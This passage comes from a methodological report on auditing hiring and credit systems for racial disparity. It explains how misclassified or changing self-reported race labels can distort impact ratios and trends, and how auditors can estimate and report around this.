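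Avijit Ghosh and colleagues compared several such methods in 2023 and found that those designed for noisy labels could perform about as well as those that rely on the labels being correct, though choosing one for practical use still took care. None of this work removes the auditor's main difficulty, which is finding out how often the labels are wrong.

### When the errors depend on the outcome

The formula fails if successful people are more or less likely than others to be mislabeled. The table shows what happens in the report's first example if 20 of the 200 Black applicants are labeled White, depending on which 20 they are.

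| Wrong labels | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 of 300 | 70 of 200 | 0.70 |
| 20 typical Black applicants labelled White | 157 of 320 | 63 of 180 | 0.71 |
| 20 forwarded Black applicants labelled White | 170 of 320 | 50 of 180 | 0.52 |
| 20 rejected Black applicants labelled White | 150 of 320 | 70 of 180 | 0.83 |
| 20 forwarded Black applicants labelled White, and 20 rejected White applicants labelled Black | 170 of 300 | 50 of 200 | 0.44 |

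With 4% of the labels wrong, the impact ratio can be as low as 0.52 or as high as 0.83. In the last row, both kinds of error exaggerate the disparity, and dividing it by (1 − a − b) would exaggerate it further.

Some sociologists think that racial labels in the United States change with a person's success. In *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, Saperstein and Penner used two decades of data from the survey of young Americans that began in 1979. They found that people's racial labels changed in response to changes in their social position, in much the same way whether the person or an interviewer chose the label. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that the interviewers' classification changed for 6% of people each year.

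The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Consequences of Racial Fluidity for Inequality in the United States* reports that Americans who succeed are more likely to identify and be seen by others as White, while those who do not succeed are more likely to identify and be seen by others as Black. If the same thing happened among a company's applicants, the errors would resemble those in the last row of the table.

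In 2016, two critiques, one by Kramer and colleagues and one by Alba and colleagues, argued that race is much more stable for most Americans than the article implied. Both teams attributed much of the apparent change to errors in the interviewers' records and said the rest was concentrated among people of Hispanic or mixed origin. Saperstein and Penner's reply, *Still Searching for a True Race?*, questioned whether it helps research on inequality to assume that everyone has one fixed race.

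The linked census data support the critics' claim that changes between Black and White are rare. Of the non-Hispanic people who reported only Black in 2000, 0.7% reported only White in 2010. About the same share of the Black group in 2010 had changed from White. Even if a system had forwarded everyone who left the group and rejected everyone who joined it, a Black selection rate of 35% would have fallen only to about 34%.

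But some evidence also links changes to social position. Anders and colleagues found that people with lower incomes changed their answers more often, with a 3% lower rate of change for each extra $10,000 of income. This finding counts changes in every direction and cannot show whether the income or the new answer came first, so it does not show that success makes people identify as White. Stronger support for that idea comes from a study of Social Security records that they cite, which found that people of higher status in young adulthood were more likely to move into the non-Hispanic White group late in life.

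The effect could matter more for Hispanic people. Liebler and colleagues cite research in which some Mexican Americans whose families had lived in the United States for generations did not report being Hispanic, especially if the family was affluent. A lender auditing its credit model would then count many of its richer Mexican American customers as White. The approval rate for Hispanic customers would look lower than it is, even if the model treated people with the same finances alike.

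Asking about race before the system makes its decision prevents the decision from influencing the answer. Income, schooling or earlier success may still affect both how people identify and how the system scores them.

### How relabelling can move a trend

Changing answers can also make a system appear to improve. Suppose a bank audits its software's credit limit decisions for 1,000 customers. At the first audit, the software approves a higher limit for 540 of 900 White customers and 40 of 100 American Indian customers. A year later, it makes the same decision about every customer.

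In the meantime, 30 customers have changed their answer from American Indian to White, and 30 have changed it from White to American Indian. The software approved 9 of those who left the American Indian group and 21 of those who joined it.

| Labels used at the second audit | White | American Indian | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the first audit | 540 of 900 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
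| New answers | 528 of 900 (59%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | 0.89 |

The bank could announce that its software now passes the four-fifths test, although no customer is better off. It could not detect the problem by checking the size of each group, because the sizes have not changed. If the customers who joined a group had done worse than those who left it, the software would have seemed to get worse instead.

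A new form or a change in public attitudes can alter who chooses a label, but the auditor usually can't see people change their answers because a job's applicants are mostly different each year. In 2010, the Census Bureau added the word "origin" to its Hispanic question. Between 2000 and 2010, about 710,000 people in the linked data changed from non-Hispanic White to Hispanic White, while 418,000 changed the other way. Liebler and colleagues suggest that the new word may have encouraged people with weak ties to their Hispanic heritage to report it. If such applicants are more successful than other Hispanic applicants, the Hispanic selection rate would rise at a company that made the same change.

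Processing can have the same effect, as the dispute over how the Bureau recoded written answers in 2020 showed. Anders and colleagues found that 89% of the people who moved into the new Middle Eastern or North African code that year had been classified as White in 2010. Counting them as White therefore gives a roughly fair comparison with earlier audits.

If the company has to change the question, it can give the old version to a random half of applicants and the new version to the rest for one hiring round. Any difference in the impact ratio between the halves then comes from the wording or chance. The Census Quality Survey instead gave the same people both instructions, to choose one race and to choose one or more, so that statisticians could compare older and newer data. When interviewers asked people who had marked both Black and White to choose one race, almost three times as many chose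 Black as White. More than a fifth still gave more than one race after a follow-up question.

### Asking a sample again

An auditor can estimate the error rates by asking a random sample of respondents the question again. The sample should include both selected and rejected applicants, and enough people from each small group. The auditor should ask again before applicants hear the result, as with the follow-up of people who did not answer.

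The second question should look like the first and reach people in the same way. Martin and Gerber (2006) warn in *Methodological Influences on Comparability of Race Measurements* that many surveys now combine several collection methods, and that adapting the race question to produce comparable results has been difficult. If applicants answered online and the auditor telephones them, the change in method may account for some of the disagreement between their answers.

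Repeating a question does not show which answer is right. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being a slip. About 2% of people will then give two different answers, so an auditor who treats the second answer as the truth will estimate twice the real error rate and overcorrect the gap. *Estimating Reliability and Bias from Reinterviews*, by Biemer and Woltman, distinguishes between using reinterviews to measure reliability and using them to measure bias. Asking the same question again measures reliability. To learn which answers are wrong, the auditor needs a more accurate source.

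To check an answer, the auditor can ask the applicant the question again without showing the earlier answer, so that they don't just copy it. If the answers differ, the form can then show both and ask which one the person wants the audit to use, with "both were right at the time" as an option. The auditor should do this on a private page, and only if the original notice said that the audit team might ask again.

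Even a fairly large sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose 100 of the applicants labelled Black answer again, and 20 of them say White is the right label. The true share is probably between 12% and 28%. If *a* is 2% and the measured gap is 11.7 points, the corrected gap is between about 14 and 17 points, before allowing for the uncertainty in *a* and in the measured gap.

The auditor should compare the error rates of selected and rejected applicants before using the formula. If the rates differ, correcting the two sets separately is safer. In the third row of the earlier table, the group labelled White contains 170 forwarded applicants, 20 of whom are really Black. If the auditor asks a random 85 of the 170 again, about 10 will say they are Black. The auditor then doubles this figure and moves 20 forwarded applicants from the White total to the Black total, which restores the true ratio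 of 0.70.

The auditor should apply this correction to the totals and leave the labels of people outside the sample unchanged. Some people in the sample will not reply, and their answers may change the most, so the auditor should also report how many replied.

### Dating labels and keeping old ones

Each answer should have its own row in the audit data, and a new answer should never overwrite an old one. Along with the boxes the person marked, the row should give

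- the date of the answer;
- the version and language of the question;
- whether the person answered online, on paper or by telephone;
- whether the person gave the answer or someone else did;
- the version of the consent notice the person saw.

For each decision the system makes, the main analysis can use the last answer the person gave beforehand. Suppose an applicant marks White in January, is rejected by the system in February, then applies again in June and marks both White and American Indian. The analysis would pair the February decision with the January answer, and the decision on the second application with the June answer.

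A correction should also apply to earlier decisions. If an applicant writes in March that their January answer was a mistake, the auditor should use the corrected answer for the February decision too. The company should accept the correction without proof, since the applicant is the authority on their own identity. But a correction made after the applicant learns the result may depend on that result, so the auditor should also calculate the ratio without these late corrections and report any difference.

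Old answers are personal data, and a history of someone's changing answers can reveal more than any single answer. It may show that a person has recently learned about a parent's background or has stopped hiding part of their own. A company may keep this history only if it said in its consent notice that it would. The notice could read, "If you answer this question again, we will keep your earlier answer and its date so that we can compare results from different years." People should be able to have an earlier answer deleted without withdrawing their current one.

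The history of answers also has to be deleted when the company promised it would be. The model notice earlier in this report sets a limit of two years, unless the law requires longer. Before deleting the individual answers, the auditor can save a table of decisions by combination of boxes checked for each version of the question. An auditor who later changes the grouping rule will need these tables, but they will not show who changed their answer.

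### Reporting results under both labels

When the same people appear in two audits, the auditor should calculate the second audit's result twice, once with their current labels and once with their labels from the first audit. For the bank, the result is 0.89 with the current labels and 0.67 with the old ones. The whole rise comes from customers who changed their answers. If the software had changed as well, the auditor could use the result with the old labels to measure how much it had improved for the customers originally in each group.

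Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Current labels show how the software treats the people who now call themselves American Indian, which is probably what those customers and a regulator want to know. The old labels are better for judging whether a repair worked. An auditor who promised to respect people's own answers should report the result from the current labels first, with the result from the old labels next to it, so that readers don't mistake a change in labels for an improvement in the software.

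People who joined after the first audit have no old label, so only the calculation with current labels can include them. The auditor should therefore report the number of people behind each figure, and repeat the current-label calculation using only people who took part in both audits. If a hiring system has few repeat applicants, that group may be too small to support any conclusion.

If the two results differ widely, the next step is to look at the customers who changed groups. The bank's software approved 30% of those who left the American Indian group and 70% of those who joined it. The bank should find out whether these two sets of customers differ in income, location or something else the software uses. The 70 customers who marked American Indian both times are also worth examining separately. The software approved 31 of them, or 44%, still well below the rate for White customers.
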